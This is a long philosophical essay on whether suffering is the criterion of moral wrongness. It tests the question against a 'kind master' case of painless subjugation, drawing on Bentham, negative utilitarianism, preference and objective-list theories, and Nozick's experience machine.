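# Is suffering the criterion of moral wrongness, and can subjugation without suffering be wrong?

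## The two questions and the terms they use

Moral philosophers disagree about what makes an act wrong. One familiar view is that cruelty, theft and slavery are wrong because they cause suffering, and that an act that causes no suffering is not wrong. Others reply that one person can wrong another without causing any pain. Philosophers often use slavery to test these views, because they can imagine it without whips, hunger or fear and then ask whether anything objectionable is left.

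Suppose a man owns a woman. The law allows him to beat her, sell her or put her to any work he likes, and no court would hear her complaint. He does none of these things, has never interfered with her choices and never will, and she is content with her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives a less extreme version, standard in the republican tradition of political thought, in which a generally well-meaning master leaves his slaves alone for the most part. He might still interfere occasionally, and his slaves might worry about the next time, so the first case is a harder test of whether subjugation without suffering can be wrong.

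What, if anything, is wrong here, and who is at fault? The obvious candidate is the master, who could free her but does not. But suppose he inherited her, dislikes owning people, and is forbidden by law to free her. Then the blame seems to shift to the people who made that law and those who keep it in force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) allows either answer, since it says that dominated people typically have cause to resent the dominator or the institutions that make the domination possible. Its example of unwanted power is a man who rejects patriarchy but may still hold unjust power over women because of what his position enables him to do. Bad weather and disease also leave people vulnerable, but nobody is responsible for a storm, and it dominates people only metaphorically. There may also be no fault to assign. Someone who thinks that only suffering matters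 will conclude that nothing is wrong, because the woman is contented.

### Two questions, not one

The case raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The suffering question is whether suffering is what makes acts wrong. The subjugation question is whether subjugation, meaning bringing or keeping someone under another's control, can be wrong when nobody suffers.

A "yes" to the suffering question forces a "no" to the subjugation question. If acts are wrong only because of the suffering they cause, and the kind master causes none, then he does nothing wrong. Refuting the suffering view, however, does not by itself show that the kind master acts wrongly.

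Suppose someone kills a hermit in his sleep. The hermit feels nothing and nobody mourns him. Few people would excuse the killer, and a natural explanation is that he took away years of life that would have been good. If that explanation is correct, the answer to the suffering question is "no". But the kind master shortens nobody's life, so a philosopher who thinks acts are wrong when they cause pain or cut lives short could reject the suffering view and still find nothing wrong with the master's household. A philosopher who also counts deception as wrong could say the same if the master is honest. To condemn the master, one has to name a feature that kind subjugation does have, such as a lack of freedom or an inferior standing, and argue that this feature makes it wrong.

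One objection to the suffering view is that causing pain is not enough to make an act wrong, since a dentist who drills a tooth causes pain and does nothing wrong. Defenders of the view can reply by weighing the pain of the drilling against the pain it prevents. Neither the objection nor the reply settles whether a master who causes no pain does wrong.

### Suffering, harm and wronging

Suffering is an experience that feels bad to the one who has it, whether bodily pain, such as a toothache, or mental distress, such as grief.

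Harm is a setback to someone's interests or well-being, and on some theories the victim need not feel it. Suppose a colleague burns a letter offering a woman the job she always wanted, and she never learns of the offer. She has lost something without having a bad experience. Even someone who measures well-being purely by feelings can accept this. Pleasure is distinct from the absence of pain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* points out, so a person can miss out on pleasure without being in pain.

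Philosophers dispute how to measure a setback. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* describes two comparative tests. On the temporal test, people suffer a harm if they are worse off than they were before. Philosophers seldom take this test seriously, because counterexamples seem to refute it. The more prominent counterfactual test compares how people fare with how they would have fared had some event not happened. Both tests can imply that the kind master does not harm his slave. A woman born into his household has not become worse off than she was before. And if her life outside it would have been poor and short, she is not worse off than she would have been, unless freedom is itself a part of well-being. Whether kind slavery harms the slave therefore depends on what a good life includes, which is much of what the parties disagree about.

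"Bad" applies to states of affairs, while "wrong" applies to acts and to standing arrangements that people are answerable for. An earthquake that flattens a village is bad, but the official who took a bribe to approve the buildings acted wrongly. This distinction allows a middle position on the kind master, that the woman's lack of freedom is bad but nobody is wronging her.

To wrong someone is to violate a claim that person holds, whether or not the violation leaves them worse off. The best-known example comes from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein. *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* (Healey 2017) quotes it. Ripstein imagines letting himself into your home while you are out, using burglary keys that don't damage the lock, and taking a nap in your bed. He wears a hairnet and lint-free, hypoallergenic pyjamas, and he is light enough not to wear the mattress. He does you no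 harm in any ordinary sense, yet most people think he wrongs you.

The nap is awkward for anyone who wants to tie wronging closely to harm. Healey discusses what the philosopher David Owens calls the injury hypothesis, that an act wrongs a person because it goes against some interest of that person. If the hypothesis is true and the nap sets back none of your interests, Ripstein does not wrong you. One could respond that the nap does set back an interest, such as an interest in controlling who uses your bed, which is valuable whether or not the control makes any further difference to your life. Healey has some sympathy for this response but prefers to drop the hypothesis. On his alternative, people's interests in privacy and autonomy justify a general rule against entering homes uninvited, and a person who breaks the rule wrongs the owner even on an occasion when no interest is set back.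 Healey claims only that such an account is available, not that he has shown it to be true.

An act can also be wrong without wronging anyone in particular. Chappell (2020), in *The Right Wrong-Makers*, mentions acts that are wrong merely because of their expected effect on welfare across the world. Nobody can complain that such an act violated a duty owed to them personally.

### Criterion and sign

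A criterion of wrongness is the feature that makes acts wrong. A sign of wrongness is a feature that usually accompanies wrong acts without making them wrong, just as a fever accompanies an infection without causing it.

A sign may be perfectly reliable and still not explain the thing it indicates. Chappell gives the example of a theist who thinks that God approves of exactly the acts that are right, but denies that God's approval makes them right. So even if a defender of the suffering view showed that every wrong act in history caused suffering, they would still have to show that the suffering made those acts wrong.

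Actual slavery involved enormous suffering. It may have been wrong because of that suffering, or because of the power that owners held, which led to suffering because people with unchecked power tend to use it. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, favored the second explanation, writing that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated". His testimony carries weight, but he had also lived through the incidents, as had nearly all slaves in the historical record.

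A criterion of wrongness is what makes acts wrong, while a decision procedure is how people choose what to do. Many people would refuse to own a slave under any circumstances, without asking how happy the slave might be, but this does not show that they reject suffering as the criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism explains that the laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but golfers need not calculate forces before they swing. Similarly, suffering could be what makes acts wrong even if people do best by following a flat rule against slavery, because they are likely to calculate badly case by case.

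### The families of theory

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of acts depends only on how good or bad their outcomes are, but it leaves open which outcomes are good. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, pointed out that the view that right acts produce the most pleasure rests on two separate claims. The first is that right acts produce the most good, and the second is that only pleasure is good in itself. A consequentialist can accept the first claim and reject the second. Under the definition in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, someone who thinks the whole point of morality is to create as much freedom as possible is also a consequentialist.

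Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong because they breach duties or rights, whatever their outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), its most familiar forms forbid certain choices even when making one would prevent other people from making more choices of exactly the same kind. For a deontologist, then, the kind master might be breaching a duty even though nobody in his house suffers.

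Moral relativism is the view that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to a moral framework, such as that of a culture. This is a claim about what it takes for any moral judgement to be true, so it does not compete directly with consequentialism or deontology, which are claims about what makes acts wrong. A relativist could find that one society's framework condemns the kind master and another's does not. (Deontologists often speak of "agent-relative" reasons, such as a parent's special reason to care for her own child. Despite the name, these have nothing to do with relativism.)

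Republican theory, named after the Roman republic and not any modern party, is a theory of freedom. Its best-known living exponent, Philip Pettit, holds that people are unfree when someone has the power to interfere with them at will, whether or not that person uses it. On this view, a kind master's slave is unfree. Republicans need another moral theory to determine whether her unfreedom makes anything wrong and how much it should count against other goods. They can treat freedom from such power as a good to promote, as a consequentialist would, or, following Rainer Forst, as a limit on what people may do to each other, as a deontologist would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on republicanism mentions both options and concedes that the foundations still need considerable work.

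### Cases with the suffering taken out

Philosophers treat reactions to imagined cases as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory*, for instance, cites such reactions as a sign that common sense distinguishes between intending a result and merely foreseeing it. As in a controlled experiment, philosophers remove one factor, keep everything else fixed and see whether the verdict changes. Ripstein includes the pyjamas and hairnet in his case because each removes one possible harm.

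The story of the kind master must rule out more than the woman's pain today. She must feel none later, and neither must her relatives or the slaves of less gentle owners encouraged by his example. Some consequentialists judge acts by their foreseeable results instead of their actual ones, so the story must also rule out that anyone could reasonably have expected suffering. If a reader accepts all of this and still thinks something is wrong, suffering cannot be the explanation.

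The standard worry about this case is that readers agree to the stipulations but still imagine suffering, by picturing a woman who lies awake wondering what her master will do. Experts can make this mistake too. In a 2021 talk, the political theorist Josiah Ober asked what could be wrong with an ideally benevolent master who does nothing to harm his servants. He began with the republican answer, that the master could always interfere, and added that the servants must always be looking over their shoulders and restraining themselves in advance. That is a realistic account of life under a master, but looking over one's shoulder is an effect on the servant, and probably an unpleasant one. A woman who is content and knows that her master will never interfere has no need to do it. The republican answer can still hold without this addition, but it then has to rest on the master's power alone.

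Ober went on to give a different answer, which he drew from Aristotle. On this view, human beings flourish by using reason and speech to govern themselves together, and a person with a master cannot do this fully, however pleasant her life is. This answer does not depend on hidden distress, but it assumes that people can be harmed without ever feeling it, and anyone who does not believe this will not accept the answer.

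A more radical doubt is whether anyone should trust reactions to cases like these. The philosopher T. L. S. Sprigge raised it to defend utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism. Utilitarianism is the view that people should produce the greatest balance of happiness over unhappiness. Its critics often cite a case in which a surgeon secretly kills one healthy patient so that his organs can save five others. Utilitarians have since replied that moral intuitions evolved to fit normal situations and are no guide to such an abnormal one. They can give the same reply about the kind master, and R. M. Hare emphasised it when he imagined an island where slavery left people happier than freedom did.

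Philosophers who work on wronging also disagree about how much unusual cases can show. Owens thinks that the central cases for analysis are the rare ones in which no harm makes the wrong worse. Healey objects that in the usual cases of a wrong such as surgery without consent, the victims have important interests at stake, and that those interests are plausibly why people care about such wrongs at all.

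Sprigge's doubt has less force against Ripstein's nap than against the kind master. A careful trespasser is easy to picture, and a reader can imagine the whole story without adding to it, whereas nobody has ever met a master who is certain never to interfere. The nap is therefore better evidence that there can be wrongs without suffering. But it is weak evidence about subjugation, because the trespasser enters a house and uses a bed, while the kind master, by stipulation, does nothing to the woman except continue to own her.

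## The view that wrongness consists in causing suffering

Someone who thinks that causing suffering makes acts wrong can simply say that torture is wrong because it causes suffering. This explanation does not depend on a religion, a theory of rights or a particular upbringing. Anyone who has had a bad toothache knows from experience what is bad about suffering.

### The case for the view

In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) asks readers to imagine that they are walking past a house and could relieve the torturous pain of someone inside at no risk to themselves. Hardly anything else they could do would seem as important, and walking on would seem about as wrong as an act can be. Vinding then asks why it should matter who is in the house or how far away it is, since the pain is just as bad for a stranger on another continent.

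Vinding, following Jamie Mayerfeld, defines suffering as an overall bad feeling at a given moment, so a slight ache during a pleasant evening does not count. He thinks nobody can define it more precisely, just as nobody can explain what red looks like except by pointing to the experience. If he is right, people learn that suffering is bad by experiencing it, without needing a teacher or tradition to tell them.

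The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart valued this independence from tradition. In his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), he set out to state an ethics without theological associations. He appealed only to benevolence, the wish that things should go well for everybody, which he expected to find in any group worth arguing with. He also thought deontologists had to answer a charge of heartlessness, because if their rules ever conflict with human welfare, they must sometimes prefer obeying a rule to preventing avoidable misery. Smart did not claim to prove any of this. He believed that ultimate moral principles express attitudes, so he could only hope his readers shared his.

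These considerations make it hard to deny that suffering is bad, but they do not show that nothing else is bad. A person with a toothache learns what toothache is like, but not whether it is also bad to be deceived or to have a master. The view that suffering is the criterion of wrongness requires the further claim that only suffering is bad, which introspection does not establish.

One argument that only suffering counts compares it with the good things that might also count. In an introduction to suffering-focused ethics, Knutsson and Vinding point out that relieving agony is urgent, while giving more pleasure to someone whose life is already free of problems is not. People call severe suffering and other major harms emergencies, but they never call a shortage of bliss one. And if nobody creates an extra happy person, there is no victim.

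Even if all of this is correct, it shows only that suffering matters more than missing pleasures. Other things, such as subjection, could still be bad. Knutsson and Vinding also say that severe suffering matters so much partly because the victim does not consent to it. Many people would agree, but a critic can ask why a lack of consent should stop mattering when the thing imposed is painless.

### Who counts, and what is wrong

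The best-known sentence about suffering in moral philosophy, Jeremy Bentham's "Can they suffer?", is about which beings the law should protect, not what makes an act wrong. Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, asked in a footnote why the law should leave animals at the mercy of anyone who wants to torment them, as it had once left slaves. He thought that the number of an animal's legs was no better a reason for this than the color of a person's skin. He also rejected the ability to reason as the test, because a grown horse is more rational than a day-old baby.

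1000-Word Philosophy's *Can They Suffer?* (2022) takes Bentham's conclusion to be that all who can suffer deserve equal consideration when it comes to suffering. This is a claim about who counts morally, and it does not imply that causing suffering is the only way to mistreat them. Similarly, if a club admits anyone who can swim, its treasurer can still cheat a member in ways unrelated to swimming.

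McMahan (2021), in *Suffering and Moral Status*, imagines a creature that feels pleasure and pain but has no memories, desires or expectations. He thinks there is reason to stop its pain for the creature's own sake. But he also thinks the creature is replaceable. If it vanished and an exact duplicate carried on having the same pleasant experiences, nothing would be lost. A person is not replaceable in this way. On McMahan's account, a person's nature gives others reasons to respect her, in addition to the reasons her pain gives them.

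He gives an example of how these reasons might combine. Suppose the creature's suffering has a badness of 100 and a person's suffering has a badness of 90. If the person's moral status doubles the strength of the reason to help her, that reason has a strength of 180, so helping her takes priority even though her suffering is less bad. Philosophers such as Peter Singer reply that "pain is pain", whoever feels it. McMahan has some sympathy with this reply, and admits that he does not find it intuitive that a cow's physical pain matters less than equal pain in a person. But even if equal pains matter equally, a defender of the suffering view must also show that there are no reasons of respect.

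Bentham did hold the stronger view that feelings settle what is wrong. He opens *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* by declaring that pain and pleasure set the standard of right and wrong. This claim is separate from the one about animals and needs its own argument.

### The argument in steps

The argument for the suffering view has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Only suffering is bad in itself.
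2. An act is wrong if, and only if, it brings about more of what is bad in itself than some alternative would have done.
3. So an act that adds no suffering is not wrong.

An act "adds no suffering" when no alternative would have led to less suffering. By this measure, a man who sits on a river bank and watches a swimmer struggle adds suffering, because throwing a rope would have led to less, even though he causes nothing in the ordinary sense. Without the words "and only if", the second premise would allow for other ways of acting wrongly, and the conclusion would not follow.

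Someone who thinks that unfreedom or inferior standing is bad in itself rejects the first premise, and deontologists reject the second. J. J. C. Smart describes how a philosopher like Ross could agree with a utilitarian about which of two acts has the better total consequences, yet still call that act unjust because the agent had promised to do the other.

People who count pleasure as well as pain can accept that suffering is the only thing bad in itself, because they regard a missing pleasure as the absence of something good. But they have to reject the second premise as it stands, because they think an act can be wrong for producing less good than an alternative would, even if it causes no more suffering. Relativists can accept both premises, but must deny that they could be true for everybody.

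### Versions of the view

Classical hedonism holds that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and suffering the only thing bad in itself. A classical utilitarian who accepts this calls an act right if no alternative would produce a greater total of pleasure minus suffering. A negative utilitarian counts only suffering and calls an act right if no alternative would produce less of it. In the example of harm without suffering, a colleague burned a woman's job offer. If the job would only have added pleasure to her life, the classical utilitarian considers the burning wrong, but the negative utilitarian does not.

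Hedonists have to accept some odd judgements about what is good. J. J. C. Smart imagined a universe with a single inhabitant, who falsely believes that other beings are in torment and is delighted by the thought. Smart disagreed with G. E. Moore and held that this universe is better than an empty one, since the sadist is happy and has nobody to hurt. He explained people's revulsion as a kind of conditioning. A child who got an electric shock whenever he tasted cheese would come to find cheese disgusting, and people similarly find sadism disgusting because in the real world sadists do harm. A hedonist could explain people's revulsion at a kind slave owner in the same way.

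Negative utilitarianism began with Karl Popper, though he was probably not a negative utilitarian himself. R. N. Smart, J. J. C. Smart's brother, gave the theory its classic criticism in 1958. *Negative Utilitarianism* reports that Popper proposed replacing the goal of the greatest happiness with "The least amount of avoidable suffering for all". But Popper also proposed two other principles, to tolerate the tolerant and to allow no tyranny, and J. J. C. Smart doubted that anyone could derive those from a concern with suffering alone. He was willing to keep Popper's proposal about suffering as a rule of thumb, because he thought people agree more readily about miseries than about goods and usually help others most by removing miseries.

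Someone might ignore pleasure altogether because they think, as Knutsson (2019) does, that no experience is better than neutral. When he examines his own experiences, he finds that even major accomplishments have brought him mainly relief, sometimes mixed with excitement, and nothing he would call positive. He thinks that what people call a pleasant experience is one with less discomfort than usual. If he is right, this answers hedonists who say that an act can be wrong because it destroys something good.

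Knutsson's answer also weakens the best argument for the view, which is that people can tell from experience that pain is bad. If they can, presumably they can also tell that some experiences are good, and many say that they can. Knutsson says that he disagrees with these people about how to label their experiences, without insisting that they are mistaken about the experiences themselves, and that he is unsure what more anyone can say. It would be hard for him to treat the badness of pain as obvious to everyone while treating the goodness of pleasure as a matter of labels.

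Most people who give suffering special priority do not go this far. Knutsson and Vinding call a view "weak negative" if it gives happiness some weight but holds that reducing suffering is generally more important. Other views in the same family add duties and rights that protect people's lives and autonomy. Knutsson and Vinding mention a principle of Ohlsson's (1979) that forbids benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable if someone else would die, suffer unbearably or be degraded as a result. Vinding likewise says that his central claim, that reducing suffering deserves a foremost priority, does not commit anyone to minimizing suffering alone.

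These weaker views are more plausible, but they do not make suffering the criterion of wrongness. Someone could think that reducing suffering is the most important thing anyone can do and still hold that the kind master wrongs his slave. Only the strict versions rule out that judgment, so they are the ones to test.

### Painless killing

Negative utilitarians have trouble explaining why it is wrong to kill an unmourned hermit in his sleep. The killing spares him every ache and illness he would have had, so by their criterion it is better than leaving him alone. R. N. Smart argued that the killing would not even have to be painless, because the toothache and illness ahead of most people outweigh the pain of a brief stab in the back.

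He also did not think that other people's grief and fear would make it wrong, on this view, to kill an ordinary victim. Mourners would have no reason to be sorry for the dead man's sake, since he is better off. A state could prevent general panic by licensing killings.

Knutsson and Vinding reply that a living person can often reduce the suffering of others, so her death may make things worse overall. That is true of nurses and parents, but then the wrongness of killing someone depends on how useful she is, and the reply doesn't explain why killing the hermit would be wrong. Knutsson and Vinding also mention views on which death is bad because it frustrates a preference for staying alive or cuts short a person's projects. Those views can explain why killing the hermit would be wrong, but anyone who holds them accepts that something other than suffering is bad, which contradicts the first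 premise.

Classical hedonists have an easier answer, because they can say the killer deprived the hermit of pleasures he would have had. Oddly, Bentham did not apply this reasoning to animals. In the same footnote he accepted killing them for food, arguing that they do not dread the future, that they are "never the worse for being dead", and that a butcher can give them a quicker death than nature would.

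The hedonist's answer fails in a case McMahan describes. A woman's remaining life will contain much more that is bad for her than good. She knows this but wants to go on living and refuses to let anyone kill her. McMahan thinks that killing her painlessly might benefit her but would still wrong her. Hedonists can object to the killing if it frightens other people, but not on her behalf, because she loses no net pleasure. Most people would say that the decision was hers. Her case is more like the kind master's household than the hermit's death is, because the complaint in her case and in the household is about who decides, not how anyone feels.

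### The benevolent world-exploder

R. N. Smart's most famous example concerns a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If people live on, some of them will certainly suffer. Using the weapon would therefore reduce suffering, and a negative utilitarian would have to say the ruler has a duty to use it. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had published a similar argument against his own theory in 1955.

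Popper could object that blowing up the world is tyrannical. Smart answered that "no tyranny" is not a basic principle in the way that reducing suffering is. He argued that tyranny is objectionable because it leads to misery in the long run, even if one generation has a benevolent tyrant, and that blowing up the world would leave no later generations to suffer.

Knutsson argues that classical utilitarians are no better off, without trying to show that negative utilitarians can escape the example. He describes a paradise that contains no suffering, whose inhabitants someone could kill and replace with beings who have slightly more well-being in total. If the inhabitants' well-being comes to 1,000 units and the replacements' would come to 1,001, classical utilitarianism implies that killing everyone is right. Knutsson finds this worse than Smart's case. People sometimes accept killing to prevent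 something terrible, as when a vet ends an injured animal's pain or a police officer shoots someone about to commit murder, but that justification doesn't apply to killing to make room for happier beings.

Classical utilitarians might answer that a good person would develop a firm disposition never to commit such a killing. Knutsson replies that this leaves the criterion unchanged, so the killing would still be right even if a good person refused to carry it out. Negative utilitarians could give the same answer, and the same reply would apply.

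Another possible defense is that the replacement case is far-fetched, whereas people will always suffer if they go on living. Knutsson is not convinced that this makes his theory more likely to recommend killing everyone in the real world. If only humans died, more wild animals might live and suffer, and nobody would be left to help them. If all life died, creatures that suffer could evolve again. He thinks the two theories are about equally likely to recommend killing everyone at some point, though he does not claim to have settled the question.

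Knutsson's argument succeeds against the classical utilitarians he addresses. They cannot reject negative utilitarianism on the grounds that it would approve of killing everyone in some imaginable case, because classical utilitarianism would too. But a critic who is not a utilitarian can use both cases to object to both theories, so the comparison does not support the suffering view against such a critic. In each case someone kills other people without asking them, and neither theory treats their refusal as a reason in itself not to kill them.

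### Whether suffering is only a sign

The objections so far accept that suffering is very important but hold that other things are too. The psychiatrist Brent Kious doubts that suffering is very important. In *How Much Does Suffering Matter?* (2025), he argues that distress about a threat to something a person cares about, such as grief for a son or fear of dying, adds little to the moral importance of the threat itself. In his view, the distress serves to draw attention to things that matter for other reasons.

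Kious's evidence is a series of paired cases that differ only in distress. In one, Konrad pistol-whips and robs two people, one of whom is briefly terrified while the other stays calm. Kious thinks Konrad wrongs them equally. In another, two patients arrive at a hospital with identical heart attacks, and only one can have the operating room first. One is terrified, and the other is calm after years of practicing meditation. Kious would flip a coin, because the calm man could reasonably complain if he lost his equal chance merely for being less afraid.

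The strongest counterexample to the suffering view involves two famine victims. Anna is slightly more malnourished than Hans, and her malnutrition has made her so apathetic that she no longer feels distress, while Hans still does. Kious says that if either has the stronger claim to food, it is Anna, even though she suffers less.

Defenders can point out that Kious has a narrow target, which excludes physical pain such as that of a burn. Such pain matters whether or not it threatens anything else. He also describes a device that causes overwhelming terror in a passer-by from across the street. The victim is not deceived and loses only his peace of mind. Kious agrees that using the device this way is clearly wrong, and that the terror makes it worse than using the device to relax the man. So distress alone can sometimes make an act wrong.

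His verdicts are also in tension with his conclusion that distress counts in its own right when other considerations are balanced. The hospital patients are alike except that one is frightened, yet he flips a coin instead of treating the frightened man first. He could reply that fear of a heart attack adds nothing to the reasons for treating the heart attack. But he gives the same verdict about two soldiers with injured toes, where operating on one would probably spare that soldier a lifetime of mild anxiety. If distress counts when other considerations are balanced, that anxiety should decide who is treated.

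These replies show that suffering matters more than Kious allows, but not that it is all that matters. Anna's case remains difficult. A defender could say that her illness matters because of the suffering it will cause later. But if without food she would drift into death without feeling anything more, a strict negative utilitarian would have no reason to feed her for her own sake, and could have a reason not to, since recovery would restore her ability to suffer.

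### What the view says about a kind master

Bentham's arguments against slavery show how someone who judges by pleasure and pain can oppose it. In *Principles of the Civil Code*, he defines slavery as a lifelong obligation to serve. His most direct argument is that slaves hate their condition. Only restraint keeps them in it, he says, and "no one who is free is willing to become a slave".

He also argues that no law can make a master's power safe. A master can gradually increase his demands, or find excuses to torment a slave who once refused him. A slave who takes him to court has to go home with him afterwards. Slaves who fear losing whatever they earn have little reason to work well or save, so slavery makes a country poorer.

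All of these arguments depend on what slavery does to people's feelings and fortunes. Bentham says that if every master had only one slave, the good and the evil might be nearly equal, and that slavery is so bad in practice partly because one master may own thousands. Some readers find this repellent. Rosen (2005) reports that Douglas Long condemned Bentham's economic writings on slavery for making no reference to "dignity, humanity, or rights".

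Bentham's main argument does not apply to the woman who is content with her kind master, because she does not hate her position. He would have doubted that she could exist, since he believed that every slave wishes to be free. But he also called it absurd to reason about people's happiness without reference to their own desires and feelings, so if she did exist he would have to take her contentment seriously. A classical hedonist could still say that the master does wrong by keeping her if she would enjoy life more in freedom. Otherwise, the hedonist can object only that the master might change.

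That risk can be a strong objection. If he has a one in a hundred chance of turning cruel, the expected suffering is a hundredth of what his cruelty would cause, which could still be a great deal. But the objection weakens as he becomes more reliable, and it disappears if he is certain never to change. R. N. Smart's explanation of why tyranny is wrong has the same limit, because it depends on the misery that tyranny eventually causes.

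The suffering view can still condemn the law that makes the woman his property. Legislators cannot tell in advance which owners will stay kind, and a law that gives all of them this power will lead to enormous suffering. Bentham similarly regarded Russian serfs who were allowed to grow rich as exceptions that should not affect the general judgement of serfdom. The master in the story is also an exception, so that general judgement does not apply to him. If keeping the woman and freeing her would lead to equally little suffering, a negative utilitarian must say that he does nothing wrong by keeping her, even if he would lose nothing by freeing her.

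## Consequentialist views that count more than suffering

A consequentialist who dislikes this verdict on the kind master can avoid it by dropping the premise that only suffering is bad in itself, while still judging acts entirely by their outcomes. She needs an account of well-being (how well a life goes for the person living it) on which someone can be worse off without feeling any worse. Preference theories and objective-list theories both provide one.

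### Wishes that fail unnoticed

On a preference theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Falsely believing that she got it is not enough. Suppose a woman gives her brother their late father's letters for safekeeping. He burns them and tells her they are safe, and she never asks to see them. When the colleague burned the job offer, a hedonist could point to the pleasure the job would have brought. The woman loses no pleasure, because she would never have read the letters. A preference theorist can still say that her brother harmed her, because she wanted the letters to survive and they did not.

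R. M. Hare, the Oxford philosopher who imagined an island of happy slaves, was a utilitarian of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he thought the aim of morality is to satisfy preferences, not to produce a feeling such as happiness. He was inclined to count all preferences, including those about things the person never learns about. The entry gives the example of the pharaoh Cheops, who wanted a big funeral. He would not experience it, but if his wish counts, a shabby burial would have been worse for him.

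It is hard to decide which wishes should count. If every wish counts, so does a man's wish that his neighbors had different diets or sex lives, even if he never finds out what they eat or do. Counting only wishes about one's own life excludes that wish but still includes Cheops's. Counting only wishes about one's own present experiences excludes both, but it brings the theory very close to hedonism, and the theory can no longer explain what was bad about burning the letters. This choice was awkward for Hare, who hoped to derive his whole theory from the logic of words like "ought" and "I". Someone without that ambition can simply count wishes about one's own life.

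Ordinary opinion does not settle whether unnoticed events can harm people. In a note to *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2013), the philosopher Dan Weijers reports that he has often asked people without philosophical training whether an event they never experience in any way could make their lives worse. They answer confidently, but often contradict themselves when he then asks about being insulted behind their backs.

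A preference theorist can condemn some kindly masters whom a hedonist has to excuse. A slave might be cheerful and rarely think about freedom but still want it, just as someone can want to see Venice for thirty years without pining for it. Her master then frustrates a lasting wish without causing her distress. But the woman in the original story is content, and if that means she has no wish to be free, she has no complaint under this theory.

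One could look instead at what she would want if she knew more. Hare borrowed from Richard Brandt the idea that the preferences that matter are those a person would have after "full exposure to logic and the facts". If learning what free people's lives are like would make the woman want one, her present contentment does not show that she is well off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that nobody could work out what a person would want with unlimited information, and that the idea leaves a lot of room for paternalism. The second worry is particularly awkward here, because anyone who overrules the woman's actual wishes for her own good is behaving rather like a master. (Whether restricted options shaped her wishes in the first place is a further problem.)

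### Goods that do not depend on wanting them

On an objective-list theory, some things make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them, so we don't need to know what the woman would want. The lists usually include freedom, knowledge and achievement as well as pleasure. A slave who has never wished for freedom can therefore be missing something good, just as a child who has never wished to read is.

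In *Damage, Flourishing, and Two Sides of Morality*, Morton defends a related idea, although he does not offer a list. He argues that when people abuse or degrade someone, "the real damage is to their capacities, and not to their experiences". Much of this damage never shows in how the victim feels, because it consists of projects she never attempts and accomplishments that were never possible for her. Morton also thinks a person can want something that damages her, as when an addict wants a drug or a woman wants to defer to the men in her life. He adds that people with little faith in their own abilities tend to be content with a small role in other people's plans. If he is right, a slave's contentment could result from the damage slavery has done to her.

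Most of Morton's evidence, though, concerns damage that people do feel, such as depression after sexual abuse, post-traumatic stress and the despair behind some drug deaths. It shows that victims may not realize what has happened to them, but not that damage would be bad if it had no effect on anyone's experience. A kind master also need not damage the woman's capacities at all, since he could pay for her education and let her write novels.

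In that case the remaining complaint is that she lacks freedom, and a defender of the list has to say what freedom is. If it means that nobody interferes with her choices, she has plenty of it, because her master never interferes. Her situation counts as a harm on this theory only if freedom is meant in roughly Pettit's sense, that nobody has the power to interfere with her choices at will.

Critics also ask how anyone could show that an item belongs on the list. Philosophers usually try to do so by imagining a life that feels at least as good but lacks that item, as they do with the kind master.

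### Nozick's experience machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick described the best-known of these cases in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you like. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, while thinking and feeling that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asked whether you would plug in.

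In Nozick's first version, people came out of the machine every two years to choose more experiences. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, they choose for life. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy run the machines, everyone else can have one too, and people don't remember plugging in. These details are meant to stop readers from refusing because they distrust the operators or have people to look after.

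Nozick expected most people to refuse the machine. If only feelings matter to how well a person's life goes, refusing is a mistake, since the machine offers better feelings than ordinary life. People who refuse seem to want to write a novel, not just to feel as if they are writing one.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes two arguments that start from the fact that most people value reality. The bad argument concludes that everyone ought to value it. This doesn't follow, just as the popularity of wealth does not show that a person who doesn't care about money is making a mistake. The better argument is that so many people care about reality for its own sake because it is valuable, and that this is the best explanation of why they care. There might be a rival explanation, which psychologists' methods can test for.

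Preference theorists usually think the experience machine doesn't undermine their theory, because people who want a real life would not get one in the tank. But some people do want to plug in, and as the entry points out, a preference theory implies that the machine would be better for them. Objective-list theorists can say that it would be worse for everyone, or at least that everyone who enters gives up something good.

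### Asking people to leave the machine

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse to plug into an experience machine because they don't want to give up the life they are used to, real or not. *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) presents the reverse case, in which you are already in the machine and can leave. Bradfield Ross quotes the story in *A Response to The Experience Machine* (2022). A stranger comes to your door and tells you that someone mistakenly plugged your brain into a machine meant for another person, and that everything you have ever experienced came from its program. You can stay and forget the conversation, or go back to your real life.

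De Brigard gave each of three versions to 24 students. When Mr. Smith told them nothing about their real lives, 54 percent chose to return to them. When he said they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, 50 percent did. When he said they were prisoners in a maximum security prison in West Virginia, three of the 24 did. In a second experiment, Mr. Smith warned participants that life outside was not at all like the life they knew, and 59 percent stayed in the machine.

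These groups are small. The figures of 54 and 50 percent differ by a single student, and chance alone could easily move either by 20 points. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that only 13 percent chose reality when De Brigard reversed the machine, but that figure comes only from the version in which the person's real life is in prison. People can value reality a great deal and still prefer a pleasant illusion to being in prison.

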